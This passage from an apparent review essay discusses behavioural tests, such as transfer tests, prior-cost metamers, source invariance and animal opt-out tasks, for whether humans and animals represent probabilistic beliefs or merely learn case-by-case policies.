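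People did not seem to learn during the test, since their responses to the new pairing were about as good in the first ten trials as in the last ten. Their weights for the practised pairing also stayed about the same, so the loss of feedback did not seem to disrupt them. Without this second check, a person who became careless when the feedback stopped might seem to have failed the transfer test.

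The second experiment compared tests within and outside the trained range, using one thrower and three amounts of spread. One group practised with narrow and wide splashes and was then tested on medium ones, while the other practised with narrow and medium splashes and was then tested on wide ones. Among the first 75 people, the median transfer score was 0.85 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Among another 164 people, the medians were 0.84 and 0.40, and the difference was significant (p = 0.02).

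A Bayesian who had learned how far the coins scatter should do equally well in both groups, so this difference counts against a full Bayesian calculation. A look-up policy could produce the same pattern, though. Each score averages a person's change from each of the two practised cues, so someone who reused the weight for one would still show a change from the other. That change would be larger than a Bayesian's for a new cue between the two, and smaller for a new cue outside them if the person reused the weight for the nearer one. The score of about 0.85 is limited evidence for a Bayesian calculation, because many other rules give nearly the right weight between two practised cues. Individual scores also varied so much that the data barely favoured perfect transfer over imperfect transfer.

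To put the scores in context, the table gives the median weights in the test phase for the larger set of people, along with the weights for an ideal player who knows the true variances.

| Spread of the splashes | Ideal weight | Practised with narrow and wide | Practised with narrow and medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.91 | 0.95 (new cue) | 0.98 |
| Wide | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.93 (new cue) |

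People who had practised with the wide splashes, and seen where the coin was each time, gave them a weight of 0.87, when the ideal was 0.62. People who had never seen wide splashes in the coin game gave them a weight of 0.93. So much of the gap between people and the ideal existed even when no transfer was needed. Both groups relied too much on the splashes and too little on what they knew about the thrower.

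Weights this close to 1 also make the transfer score sensitive to small measurement errors. A weight of 0.98 implies a prior variance 49 times the person's error variance, and a weight of 0.99 implies one 99 times as large. An error of 0.01 in the weight can therefore roughly double the estimate of what the person believes. Lin and colleagues removed extreme cases and checked that the pattern of results did not depend on this problem, but they acknowledge that losing participants is a shortcoming. They suggest that future studies choose variances that lead to lower weights.

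The score also assumes that a person's estimates of the variances stay the same between training and test. *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* provides some indirect support for this. People in that study gave the evidence an average weight of 0.63 in one session and 0.65 in another, and they departed from the ideal in three of the four conditions both times. But the transfer score is about individuals, who can change even when the average stays the same.

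Lin and colleagues compared the Bayesian model with several alternatives. In one, people learn a straight-line relationship between reliability and weight. In another, they remember a sample of 5 or 20 earlier coin positions and average them, giving more weight to the ones near the splashes. The Bayesian model fitted best in both experiments, and the straight-line model predicted no transfer outside the trained range. The researchers suggest that people learn an approximation to the posterior that works well for conditions like those they have practised and less well further away.

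### How a system without separate beliefs can pass

A smooth rule can match the Bayesian prediction even outside the trained range. Suppose the look-up player has noticed that his weight fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when the SD of the cue increased by 1 cm, and assumes that every further centimetre multiplies it by the same factor, 0.625. For the very blurred cue with an SD of 4 cm, his weight is 0.8 × 0.625³ = 0.195, and the combiner's is 0.2. No realistic experiment could tell the two players apart with this cue. At an SD of 1.5 cm, their weights would be 0.63 and 0.64.

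A still more blurred cue would not help much, because at an SD of 8 cm the look-up player's weight would be 0.03 and the combiner's 0.06. Changing the prior would be better. The experimenter could reveal a series of targets with no cues, scattered with an SD of 4 cm instead of 2, and then bring back the sharp and blurred cues without feedback. The combiner's weights would rise to 0.94 and 0.8. The look-up player's would stay at 0.8 and 0.5, because his rule does not depend on how widely the targets scatter. Passing tests on two different components is much better evidence than passing a test on one.

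People can also pass a transfer test because of long experience outside the laboratory. Lin and colleagues point out that some studies with good transfer varied the contrast of an image, and people have been looking at faint and clear images all their lives. A participant who seems to work out a suitable response to a new contrast on the spot may have learned it years ago, case by case. The people in the touch-screen experiments had likewise spent years reaching for things next to other things they didn't want to knock over. Evolution could have a similar effect by building in good responses to the kinds of uncertainty that our ancestors often met.

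An experimenter can reduce this problem by using a signal of reliability that means nothing outside the experiment, such as the colours in Sato and Kording's task. People don't learn in everyday life that one colour of cue is more reliable than another. The same precaution applies to tests of animals and trained networks, where experimenters can sometimes control or inspect the whole training history.

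### How a system with separate beliefs can fail

A Bayesian with mistaken beliefs can appear to fail a transfer test. Suppose the combiner thinks that every cue has a quarter of its true SD. She gives a weight of 0.94 to the cue with an SD of 2 cm and 0.8 to the new cue, which has an SD of 4 cm. An experimenter who expected a weight of 0.2 for the new cue would say that she had failed badly, but she has combined it correctly with her old prior, given what she believes about the cue.

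Kiryakova and colleagues found some evidence of such a mistake in the octopus game. In a control task, they measured how accurately people could find the centre of a cloud of dots. They then compared three ways of predicting people's weights. The most accurate assumed that people allowed for their own errors in finding the centre but ignored that the centre itself was often some way from the octopus. Even this prediction was too low. People may also have had trouble remembering the priors, in which case it would make sense to rely on them less.

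The transfer score is supposed to correct for mistakes like these, but it can do so only if the researchers have measured the right beliefs. A player might also misunderstand how the game works. If she suspects that the octopus's habits change over time, she should give less weight to where it was before. When a new kind of cue appears, she could reasonably wonder whether the hiding places have changed too. An experimenter who thinks only one component has changed would then be wrong about the task as the player understands it.

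Heavy demands on memory might also cause failure. A player in the octopus game had to keep track of two priors and three kinds of cue, and someone who can use a prior in a simple game might take a shortcut in a complicated one. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The hint about the octopuses seemed to help, but Lin and colleagues found little difference between people who learned two priors one after the other and people who learned both at once. This comparison may not have changed the demands on memory much, because both groups had to remember two priors in the end. In the second experiment, people had only one prior to remember and still transferred poorly outside the trained range.

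A small experiment can also miss transfer that did happen. When people rely too heavily on the cue in every condition, the difference between conditions can be smaller. In the example of the combiner with mistaken beliefs, the weight falls by only 0.14 from one cue to the next, rather than the 0.3 the experimenter expects. To detect an effect half as large with the same confidence, an experimenter needs about four times as many people. Lin and colleagues calculated that their task needed 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. Kiryakova and colleagues had 26 people in their first experiment and 12 in their second, and they note that the difference they didn't find in the first may have been too small to detect.

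## Other behavioural tests: equal policies, new sources of uncertainty, new tasks

Researchers have proposed, and in some cases run, other behavioural tests that are harder to pass or fail by accident than simple transfer tests. In one, a brief drop in people's performance is the sign of separate beliefs.

### A change that leaves the best policy alone

The best policy depends on the prior and the cost function together, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, turned such cancellations into a test. Their *metamers* are different pairs of prior and cost function that call for the same policy. (Vision scientists use the word for physically different lights that look the same.)

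The hidden-target game gives an example of such a pair. With the blurred cue, the ideal weight is 0.5, so the best response to a cue at x is 0.5x, measured from the usual place. Suppose the experimenter moves the centre of the hiding places 2 cm to the right without changing their scatter. The best estimate of the target's position becomes 0.5x + 0.5 × 2, which is 1 cm further right for every cue. She also changes the penalty to the squared distance from a spot 1 cm to the left of the target, so players should point 1 cm to the left of their best estimate. The two changes cancel, and the best response is still 0.5x.

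The look-up player has nothing to learn after the switch, because his policy is still the best one. Cues now appear further to the right, but he already has a response for a cue at any position. His corrections depend on how far he was from the best-scoring spot, so they still average zero, as they did before the switch.

The combiner has to learn a new centre and a new scoring rule, and will probably learn them at different speeds. Suppose each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error in her belief about the centre and a twentieth of the remaining error in her belief about the scoring. After n trials she points 0.95ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ cm too far right. Her pointing error starts at zero, grows to about 0.26 cm after 13 or 14 trials, and shrinks to less than 0.05 cm by the 60th. If the experimenter announces the new scoring and the combiner adopts it at once, she starts 1 cm too far left and drifts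 back as she learns the new centre.

In this test, a temporary error in a predictable direction is evidence of separate beliefs. Smooth rules for extrapolating to new cues can't produce this error, since the cue is an old one. The experimenter can also leave the feedback on, because she wants to watch people learn.

The absence of an error is weaker evidence for a look-up policy, because a combiner who learned both components at the same speed would make two errors that cancelled on every trial. The two changes also have to be matched to the cue to cancel. With the sharp cue, whose ideal weight is 0.8, moving the centre raises the best estimate by only 0.4 cm while the scoring still lowers the best response by 1 cm, so the best policy shifts 0.6 cm to the left. An experimenter could use this shift as a test by bringing back the sharp cue, without feedback, once everyone had settled with the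 blurred one. The combiner would point 0.6 cm further left than she used to with that cue, and the look-up player would point where he always had.

The experimenter also has to know what people are trying to minimise. Bayesian models very often assume squared error, but *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* (Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf, 2026) describes more complicated cost functions. If a player cares partly about points and partly about touching the target itself, the new scoring will move his aim by less than 1 cm and won't cancel the new prior. He would then have to change his policy even if he had learned it case by case.

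### Timing an interval and steering a cursor

Sohn and Jazayeri tried the method on two kinds of task that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory. One was interval timing, in which people judge how long something lasted. The other was visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people learn to aim to one side. People behaved as though they had learned the prior and the cost function separately in the timing task, but not in the rotation task.

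So there may be no general answer to whether people are combiners or look-up players. The rotation result weakens the case for inner probabilities in similar tasks, such as Körding and Wolpert's reaching experiment, where people also had to compensate for a displaced cursor. It doesn't refute that case, because the two tasks displaced the cursor in different ways, and because people who learned the prior and the cost at the same speed would show no disturbance.

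The timing result is evidence against a pure look-up policy, but a system's separate components need not be probabilities. A third player could remember the usual place as a single position and how far to aim to one side as a single distance. She learned her weight of 0.5 by trial and error and has no record of how widely the targets scatter. The switch in the hidden-target game would disturb her just as it disturbs the combiner.

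To identify this player, the experimenter could use a pair that changes the scatter. If the prior variance rose from 4 to 12, the ideal weight for the blurred cue would rise from 0.5 to 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75. Suppose the experimenter also added a penalty of half the squared distance between the usual place and where the player pointed. The best response would then be to point two thirds of the way from the usual place to the best estimate, which brings the weight back to 0.5. A combiner would have to relearn the scatter, while the third player has no record of it. Both would have to learn the penalty, so the experimenter would need to compare the directions of their errors. If the combiner learned the scatter faster than the penalty, she would follow the cue too closely for a while, whereas the third player could err only by following it too little.

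### Doubt, or only darkness

Even a player who responds sensibly to poor evidence might not represent how unsure he is. Lippl and colleagues describe someone who, because it is dark, distrusts her estimate of when a car will arrive. She might be unsure how fast the car is going, or she might have learned to discount her estimates of speed in the dark. They use the term *representational indeterminacy* for the difficulty of telling whether a state represents uncertainty or something that causes it.

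Their solution is to look for *source invariance*. Suppose heavy rain at noon, a dry night and drizzle at dusk all make a person's speed estimates equally unreliable. A state that stands for her uncertainty should be the same in all three cases, but a state that stands for rain should be strong in the first, absent in the second and weak in the third. If many combinations of rain and darkness produce the same state whenever they produce the same uncertainty, the simplest explanation is that the state stands for uncertainty.

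Lippl and colleagues focus mainly on brain activity, and they cite one study that found such a signal in monkeys' visual cortex but did not measure behaviour. A behavioural version could teach people a new response with one source of uncertainty and test it with another. Showing that people respond alike to rain and darkness in a familiar task is not enough, since they could have learned the two responses separately.

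In the hidden-target game, for example, the experimenter could again penalize pointing too far right four times as heavily as pointing too far left, but let both players learn the ideal shifts from feedback (0.75 cm to the left after a sharp cue and 1.2 cm after a blurred one). The experimenter then stops the feedback and flashes a sharp cue so briefly that people misplace it by as much as they misplace the blurred one. Both players saw this flash earlier, under the old penalties, so they know how reliable it is. The combiner shifts her aim by 1.2 cm. A player who has linked the larger shift to blur shifts by only 0.75 cm, because the flashed cue isn't blurred.

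This example also shows why source invariance is useful. With five levels of rain and five of darkness, someone with no common measure of uncertainty would have to learn 25 responses for every new task. Lippl and colleagues think that evolution or training could produce source invariance in small steps, because even partial invariance makes new tasks easier to learn.

However, a state that is the same for rain and darkness might represent how well the person can see rather than uncertainty. The evidence is better if the sources of uncertainty have nothing else in common, and in the hidden-target game one of them can be the prior. A prior variance of 4 and a cue variance of 4 give a posterior variance of 2, and so do a prior variance of 3 and a cue variance of 6. In the second case the cue is less reliable but the targets stay closer to their usual place, so the player should be exactly as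 unsure as in the first.

The state also has to represent uncertainty about the specific feature in question, a requirement that Lippl and colleagues call *feature specificity*. Someone can be sure of a car's distance but unsure of its speed. A state that responded equally to both kinds of doubt might only be a general effect of being unsure, such as tension. Researchers can test whether a state represents uncertainty about a pattern's angle by making the pattern's colour or shape harder to judge and checking whether the state stays the same.

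A strict requirement of source invariance would rule out some sensible reasoners, because it helps to remember why one is unsure. For example, a torch is useful in the dark but not in fog. Lippl and colleagues accept that a group of neurons could represent both the uncertainty and its source. They treat invariance as a matter of degree and set no minimum number of sources. This seems right, but it means two researchers with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether a system has passed.

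A system could also be perfectly source-invariant without reasoning by probability. If the look-up player kept one running average of his squared misses for the blurred cue and another for the brief flash, both would settle at 2. He would have a common measure of expected error for the two sources, but no prior or likelihood.

### Using one task to predict another

Lippl and colleagues add a second requirement, *probabilistic transfer*, because model indeterminacy means that a good fit to one task proves little. Researchers should use the first task only to measure what a person's generative model would have to be, then use that same model, unchanged, to predict what she will do on a second task. Her beliefs don't have to be true. Someone who greatly overestimates how fast cars go can pass if the same overestimate explains her behaviour on both tasks.

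The transfer score in *Are we really Bayesian?* also used each person's own estimates, but it measured changes in the cue weight. Lippl and colleagues argue that cue weights cannot show that someone uses probabilities. Minimising the sum of two penalties, one for straying from the cue and one for straying from the usual place, gives the same weights. A person could store a penalty for each cue and another for each set of hiding places, add the two that applied, and have the ideal weight for every new combination.

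Lippl and colleagues therefore don't count Sato and Kording's experiment as probabilistic transfer, although people in it gave a suitable weight to a combination of cue and prior that they hadn't encountered before. The experiment is still good evidence against a look-up policy, because a look-up player has no separate penalties to combine. If a person's penalty for straying from the usual place gets steeper whenever the targets scatter less, the penalty does much of what a belief about the scatter would do. But the sum of penalties need not provide any measure of how unsure she is about the answer.

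A stricter test needs a task whose answer depends on that uncertainty. One such task requires *marginalisation*, which here means averaging a quantity over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose people learn that the reward for a rod is the square of its length, so the reward is 9 for a rod of length 3 and 25 for a rod of length 5. They practise with rods they can see clearly. Then they see rods through fog and have to say what the average reward for each will be.

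Write the length as x = μ + e, where μ is the person's best estimate and e is an error with a mean of zero and an SD of σ. Then

x² = μ² + 2μe + e²

The middle term averages to zero and the last one to σ², so the expected payment is

**μ² + σ²**

For a best estimate of 3 and an SD of 1, the answer is 10. For example, a rod that is equally likely to be 2 or 4 long pays 4 or 16, which averages 10. In thicker fog, with an SD of 2, the answer is 13. Someone who just squares her best estimate will say 9 however thick the fog is. The practice trials didn't teach anyone to add 1 or 4, so a person who adds the right amount is probably averaging over a range of possible lengths.

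A rule of thumb such as "expect more when unsure" would get the direction right, so Lippl and colleagues recommend testing several functions. If the payment is exp(x), the average is exp(μ + σ²/2). They also suggest asking for the most likely value of the new quantity, which for exp(x) is exp(μ − σ²). Finding this value requires a *change of variables*, which converts probabilities for x into probabilities for some function of x.

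For μ = 1 and σ = 1, the average payment is about 4.5 and the most likely payment is 1. Someone who ignored her uncertainty would answer 2.7 to both questions, so taking it into account should raise the first answer and lower the second. A few very large payments pull the average up. The most likely payment is low because the exponential function spreads the larger values of x over a wide range of payments, leaving little probability near any one of them. Getting both answers right at several levels of fog would be hard with a rule of thumb.

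The fog has to vary because, if σ were always 1, a person with no uncertainty who had learned the function x² + 1 would also answer μ² + 1.

### An experiment with an option to decline

The squared and exponential payments are illustrations, but Lippl and colleagues also propose a full experiment. People look at a striped pattern and judge whether an arrow is rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from the stripes. Low contrast or added noise makes some patterns hard to judge. A correct answer earns a reward, but people can opt out for a smaller, certain reward when unsure. In a second task, they can't opt out, and correct answers earn more for one direction than for the other. They first practise with the new rewards in a limited range of viewing conditions, then face the full range.

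Suppose a correct answer in the first task earns 10 points and opting out earns 7. People should opt out when their chance of being right is below 70%. If a person's belief about the arrow's rotation is a bell curve with an SD of s, that chance is below 70% when the rotation seems to be less than 0.52s in either direction. Someone who opts out below 2.6 degrees at low contrast therefore behaves as if her SD were 5 degrees.

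Suppose a correct "clockwise" in the second task now earns 30 points and a correct "anticlockwise" earns 10. She should answer "clockwise" whenever its probability is above a quarter, even if "anticlockwise" is more likely. She should answer "anticlockwise" only when the arrow seems more than 0.67s anticlockwise, which is 3.4 degrees at low contrast. The researchers can predict this before she has tried the new rewards at low contrast.

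Passing would show that a person has a graded measure of doubt and can put it to a new use, but it would be weaker evidence that the measure is a probability. Both limits in this example are fixed multiples of s, so a person with a vague feeling of doubt that grew in proportion to s could learn during practice how far to move her limit for a given amount of doubt, then scale the move up or down. The squared and exponential payments are harder to get right this way, because people practise them only when they are certain.

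### Results from related experiments

Some existing experiments come close to parts of this programme. In one by Whiteley and Sahani (2008), described by Lippl and colleagues, people judged which of two images was shifted further to the left or right. The two answers earned different rewards, so the best choice depended on both the rewards and the probabilities. People did almost as well as possible without immediate feedback, which is consistent with them averaging over probabilities for both positions.

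Predictions from one task to another have had mixed success. In *Context-specific and context-invariant computations of interval timing*, Pourmohammadi and Sanayei (2023) tested 41 people on perceiving intervals and timing movements, with responses made by hand or by eye. A Bayesian model of the hand responses could not account for biases in the eye responses, or vice versa. Nor could a model of one kind of timing task account for biases in the other.

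This could mean that people have a separate policy for each task. Pourmohammadi and Sanayei conclude instead that the internal measurement of the interval differs between contexts. If so, even a Bayesian with a single prior would show different biases, because she would combine that prior with different evidence in each context. A failed prediction is therefore easier to interpret when both tasks use the same evidence.

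*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* had a more positive result. The researchers compared a model in which each person used one prior for two decision tasks with one in which they used a separate prior for each. The single-prior model did better, as they had predicted, and an estimated 58% of participants followed it in the first block of trials and 69% in the second. But the researchers fitted both models to both tasks at once, whereas probabilistic transfer requires fitting the prior to one task and predicting the other. A general tendency such as optimism could also make a single prior fit well.

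Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, recommend comparing models over many conditions of a single task. Their hypothesis is that the mind explicitly applies Bayes' rule, even if it starts from false priors. They suggest asking people to judge the orientation of striped patches with four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. Rival models that make the same predictions for a few of these 64 conditions are unlikely to do so for all of them. The design would be more informative if people practised only some of the conditions and were tested on the rest without feedback, since otherwise they could learn a response to each one.

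The explicit-Bayes hypothesis is narrower than the process claim. Xue and Rahnev would exclude from it certain models that use *amortised inference*, in which a system learns to map evidence directly to a posterior without multiplying a prior by a likelihood each time. The network that Govindarajan and colleagues trained to locate sounds works in much this way. It outputs a distribution over locations without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

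### Beliefs that serve only one purpose

Probabilistic transfer may be too strict as a definition. Imagine an animal whose brain computes an accurate posterior for a predator's position and uses it only to decide how far to run. The less sure the animal is, the further it runs. It could not use the posterior to adjust if running took more effort, or to get food by indicating where the predator was. The process claim is true of this animal, because a state that stands for a belief produces its behaviour. But the animal would fail any test that required it to use the belief in a new task.

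Lippl and colleagues accept that some probabilistic representations fall outside their theory. A system might always represent a distance as its measurement plus or minus 10%, so that a measurement of 10 metres becomes 9 to 11 metres and one of 15 metres becomes 13.5 to 16.5. They leave such cases out because behaviour can't distinguish them from a representation of 10 or 15 metres with no uncertainty. This is a good reason not to look for them with behavioural tests, but it doesn't show that they don't exist. Lippl and colleagues also allow that transfer comes in degrees, so a representation that supports two new tasks is a better candidate than one that supports none, though the animal's posterior would still get the lowest possible score.

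Human confidence may be an example of a belief with limited uses. An ideal reasoner's confidence in a judgement depends on both the quality of the evidence and the prior. *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* found that people's confidence seems to ignore the prior. Xue and Rahnev also cite comparisons in which the best models based confidence on the strength of the sensory evidence without applying Bayes' rule, although they call these findings preliminary. Yet in many of the experiments in earlier sections, people's choices did depend on a prior. If both findings hold for the same people in the same task, those people have a prior that guides their choices but does not affect the confidence they report, and it would be wrong to conclude from their reports that they have no prior.

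It therefore seems better to treat probabilistic transfer as strong evidence for a belief than as part of what a belief is. When a system gives the right answers for several new functions at several levels of uncertainty, its success is hard to explain without a belief. If a system fails, it might have no belief, or it might have one that affects only one kind of response. Behaviour is hard to use to tell these cases apart, because a posterior that controls only how far an animal runs can produce the same running as a look-up policy.

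## Animals that decline hard trials, and other tests without language

Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, can't ask a rat why it did something, so they have had to separate knowledge from habit using behaviour alone. They often use the same logic as the transfer tests for people. Their arguments over what animals know have also produced useful controls.

### Spoiling the reward

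Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and got the other whatever they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats dislike one of the foods by giving them a drug that made them ill after eating it. They then put the lever back, but it no longer delivered anything. Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than rats that had come to dislike the free food.

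This procedure, *outcome devaluation*, is a transfer test that changes the cost function. Suppose a rat has stored only a tendency to press the lever, which grew a little with each pellet. The illness came when there was no lever to press, so it did not weaken that tendency. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rat can't learn that pressing now leads to food it dislikes, and it will press as much as before. A rat that has stored what the lever delivers can combine this with its new dislike and press less from the start. Both groups had been ill and both got nothing for pressing in the test, so neither the illness nor the lack of pellets explains the difference.

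The stored expectation may be very simple. A rat could pass the test if it had recorded only that pressing brings this food, not how likely the food is.

Long practice can also eliminate the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain such findings with two systems for choosing actions. One, associated with the prefrontal cortex, predicts what an action will lead to, which makes good use of limited experience but takes a lot of computation. The other, associated with a deeper region called the dorsolateral striatum, keeps a single running value for each action. This value takes little computation to use, but it needs long experience to become accurate and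 doesn't change when the food is devalued. They propose that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain, and after enough practice that is often the second.

A well-practised rat that fails the test may still know what the lever delivers, because its failure shows only that any such knowledge did not control its pressing. The same could be true of a monkey after months of training on a computer.

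### Letting an animal decline

Outcome devaluation tests for a stored outcome but not for doubt. To study doubt, researchers give animals an *opt-out task*, in which they can decline a trial instead of answering. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, describes the first of these experiments, which Smith's group ran with a bottlenosed dolphin in 1995. The dolphin pressed one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. A third paddle replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely used it after the lowest tones, and used it more as the tones approached 2,100 hertz. It also slowed down and wavered between the paddles when the tones were hard to tell apart, according to Eaton, Billette and Vonk (2020), in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*

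Many researchers took such results as signs of *metacognition*, the ability to monitor one's own knowledge and act accordingly. They came to expect a metacognitive animal to decline harder trials more often. They also expected it to be more accurate on trials it chooses to take than on trials it is forced to take, because it will have skipped the ones it would have failed.

Rats can meet both standards. Crystal and Foote describe their own experiment in *Metacognition in animals*. Three rats judged whether a noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds was short or long. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined most often when the noise was of medium length. They were also less accurate on these hard trials when they had no chance to decline.

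### A table of pellets

A rat could do all this without monitoring anything. *Metacognition in animals*, by Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, proposes a model in which the rat perceives a noise's length with some error, then makes whichever response yields the most food on average for noises that seem that long. This is a look-up policy with a third response added. The paper calculates these averages with Bayes' theorem, since the value of answering "short" depends on the probability that the noise was short. But a rat could arrive at the same values by averaging the pellets it got, just as the look-up player in the hidden-target game arrived at the ideal cue weight without estimating a variance.

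If the rat cared only about the number of pellets, it would never decline, because even a blind guess earns three on average. The model therefore assumes that n pellets are worth n^c to the rat, where c is less than 1. The best-fitting value was 0.46. If the rat has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p × 6^0.46 and declining is worth 3^0.46. It should decline whenever p is less than (3/6)^0.46, or about 0.73.

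Such a rat is also more accurate on the trials it chooses to answer than on those it is forced to answer. Suppose a noise of 3.5 seconds, which counts as short, seems to last 2.8 seconds half the time and 4.2 seconds the other half. A rat that declines anything that seems to last between 3 and 5 seconds will answer only when the noise seems to last 2.8 seconds, and will always be right. If forced to answer every time, it will be right only half the time. The rat can do this using only the apparent length of the noise, without estimating its own accuracy.

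The model predicts that the rats would be more accurate on chosen trials at every duration, but they were more accurate only on the hardest. Still, Crystal and Foote accept that a simple model of this kind can explain their rats' behavior.

### Forgotten pictures

Declining a memory test seems harder to explain this way, because nothing on a screen shows how well a monkey remembers. In an experiment that Hampton published in 2001, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and waited between 12.5 and 200 seconds. On a third of trials, they then had to take a memory test. On the rest, they could take it or decline it for a pellet of ordinary monkey food. Choosing the original picture from a set earned a peanut, which they preferred to the pellet, and a wrong choice earned nothing. The monkeys declined more often after longer delays. At long delays, one of them was also more accurate on tests it had chosen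 than on forced ones.

The first version of Jozefowiez and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that monkeys would decline more often as the delay grew and then, after long delays, less often. It treats forgetting as a growing error in what the monkey remembers. Suppose two pictures are at −1 and 1 on a scale, and a monkey declines when its memory falls between −0.3 and 0.3. If its memory of the picture at 1 has an SD of 0.5, that memory falls in the range about 8% of the time. With an SD of 1, the figure rises to about 15%, but with an SD of 3 it drops back to about 8%, because an error that large usually puts the memory well outside the range.

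The prediction improved once Jozefowiez and colleagues assumed that monkeys also use the delay as a cue. A monkey could learn that tests after long delays bring less reward. The monkey that was no more accurate on tests it chose to take behaved as if it were using only the delay.

Hampton calls a cue like this *public*, because anyone watching could use it. A person with a stopwatch could predict the monkey's errors without access to its memory. A *private* cue, such as whether a picture comes to mind, is available only to the animal. Researchers can't observe private cues directly, so they have to rule out the public ones.

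### Choosing before the test appears

In many opt-out tasks, the animal sees the possible answers and the option to decline at the same time. An animal that doesn't know the answer may look back and forth between the choices, and it could learn to decline whenever it does this. It may also decline because its tendency to pick any of the answers is weaker than its tendency to decline. Hampton's monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared, which rules out both explanations.

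Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* that orangutans and gorillas tended to decline trials when they lacked information about where food was hidden. But only one animal in each experiment did so when they had to decide before the memory test. Rhesus monkeys have done better. Brown found in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* that their choices still varied with the difficulty of a memory test that had not yet appeared.

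But having animals choose before the test doesn't remove every public cue. When they decided whether to take the test, Hampton's monkeys had already experienced the delay, and Crystal and Foote's rats had already heard the noise.

### Holding back the feedback

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) tried to stop animals from learning which stimuli were poorly rewarded. People and two monkeys judged whether boxes of pixels were sparse or dense, with the option to decline. Feedback came only at the end of each block of trials, in scrambled order, so that neither the people nor the monkeys could connect a reward or a penalty with a particular answer. The people and one of the monkeys still declined adaptively.

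The boxes had 41 levels of density, and the border between sparse and dense was at level 21. This monkey declined equally often at levels 12 and 20, but when it answered, it was right more than 90% of the time at level 12 and less than a quarter of the time at level 20. If it had learned which boxes it was rarely rewarded for, it should have declined far more at level 20. It seems to have put the border at about 16 and declined the boxes near there, so it may have responded sensibly to a mistaken idea of the task.

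Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) argue in *Reinforcement and Metacognition* that the monkey might instead have had a weak tendency to decline every trial, and declined when its tendencies to answer "sparse" and "dense" were even weaker. They also reject Smith's group's view that declining should earn no reward. If a quiz-show contestant can win $1,000 for a correct answer, and neither wins nor loses anything for a wrong answer or for saying "don't know", she should guess even when she knows that she has no idea. An animal likewise needs some reason to decline, so Jozefowiez and colleagues think the question is what information it uses to decide.

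### Taking the response to a new task

If declining a trial depends on payoffs learned for particular stimuli, it shouldn't carry over to very different ones. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* (2006), Washburn, Smith and Shields gave monkeys pairs of new shapes for six trials each. One shape in each pair earned a reward, and the monkeys could use an "uncertain" response to get a hint. They used it more on the first trial with a pair, when they couldn't know the answer, than on later trials.

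This kind of transfer is far from automatic. In *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*, Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues (2013) describe baboons that learned to match pairs of coloured items by whether the items in each pair were the same, but failed when a gap separated the items. They suggest that the uncertain response transfers more easily because it doesn't require an animal to understand complex relations. They also point out that Washburn and colleagues' monkeys already knew the tasks, though not with the uncertain response. The monkeys could have learned earlier that a first choice between new shapes is rewarded only half the time, and then used newness as a cue.

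*Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, by Kornell, Son and Terrace, reports results that are harder to explain by payoffs. The monkeys first learned to bet on their answers in a perceptual task, then did a memory task. They saw six pictures, picked out one of them from a set of nine, and bet on their answer by touching one of two icons. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward only if the answer was correct, while the low-confidence icon earned a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

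A monkey that had only memorized the payoffs for the perceptual task would not know from them how to bet on a remembered picture. Jozefowiez and colleagues concede that their model may fail here, but add that some other model without metacognition might succeed. For example, the monkeys may have bet low whenever they had been slow to answer, since hesitation often accompanies errors in both kinds of task. However, in a later experiment that Subias and colleagues review, monkeys' bets did not depend on their reaction times as long as a region of the prefrontal cortex was working normally.

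Monkeys' bets track their errors in both perception and memory, which suggests that they have a common measure of doubt. Source invariance requires this sort of evidence, though these results cover only two sources. Subias and colleagues also describe evidence that monkeys judge their own performance more consistently within a task than between tasks, so the measure may be only partly shared.

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues combined the two controls in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*. They moved humans and monkeys between very different tasks and gave them delayed, rearranged feedback. The monkeys still declined the hardest trials. But Le Pelley (2012) argued in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?* that simple reinforcement learning can explain even this result.

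An animal can still learn from delayed feedback. Suppose a correct answer is worth one pellet, an error is equivalent to losing two, and a monkey is right 60% of the time on some stimulus. Answering is then worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 pellets on average, and declining is worth zero. If the monkey does equally well on the other trials, its total for a block will be 0.2 pellets higher on average for each time it declines this stimulus. A monkey that credited the total to every choice in the block could eventually learn to decline, but this would take many blocks, so the first few blocks of a new task provide the best evidence.

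### Looking before choosing

Some tests require almost no training. In *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, each of 120 monkeys made a single decision, so none had a chance to learn how to respond during the experiment. Each monkey watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search the right place, while those whose view had been blocked tended to go to a central spot from which they could look into both tubes.

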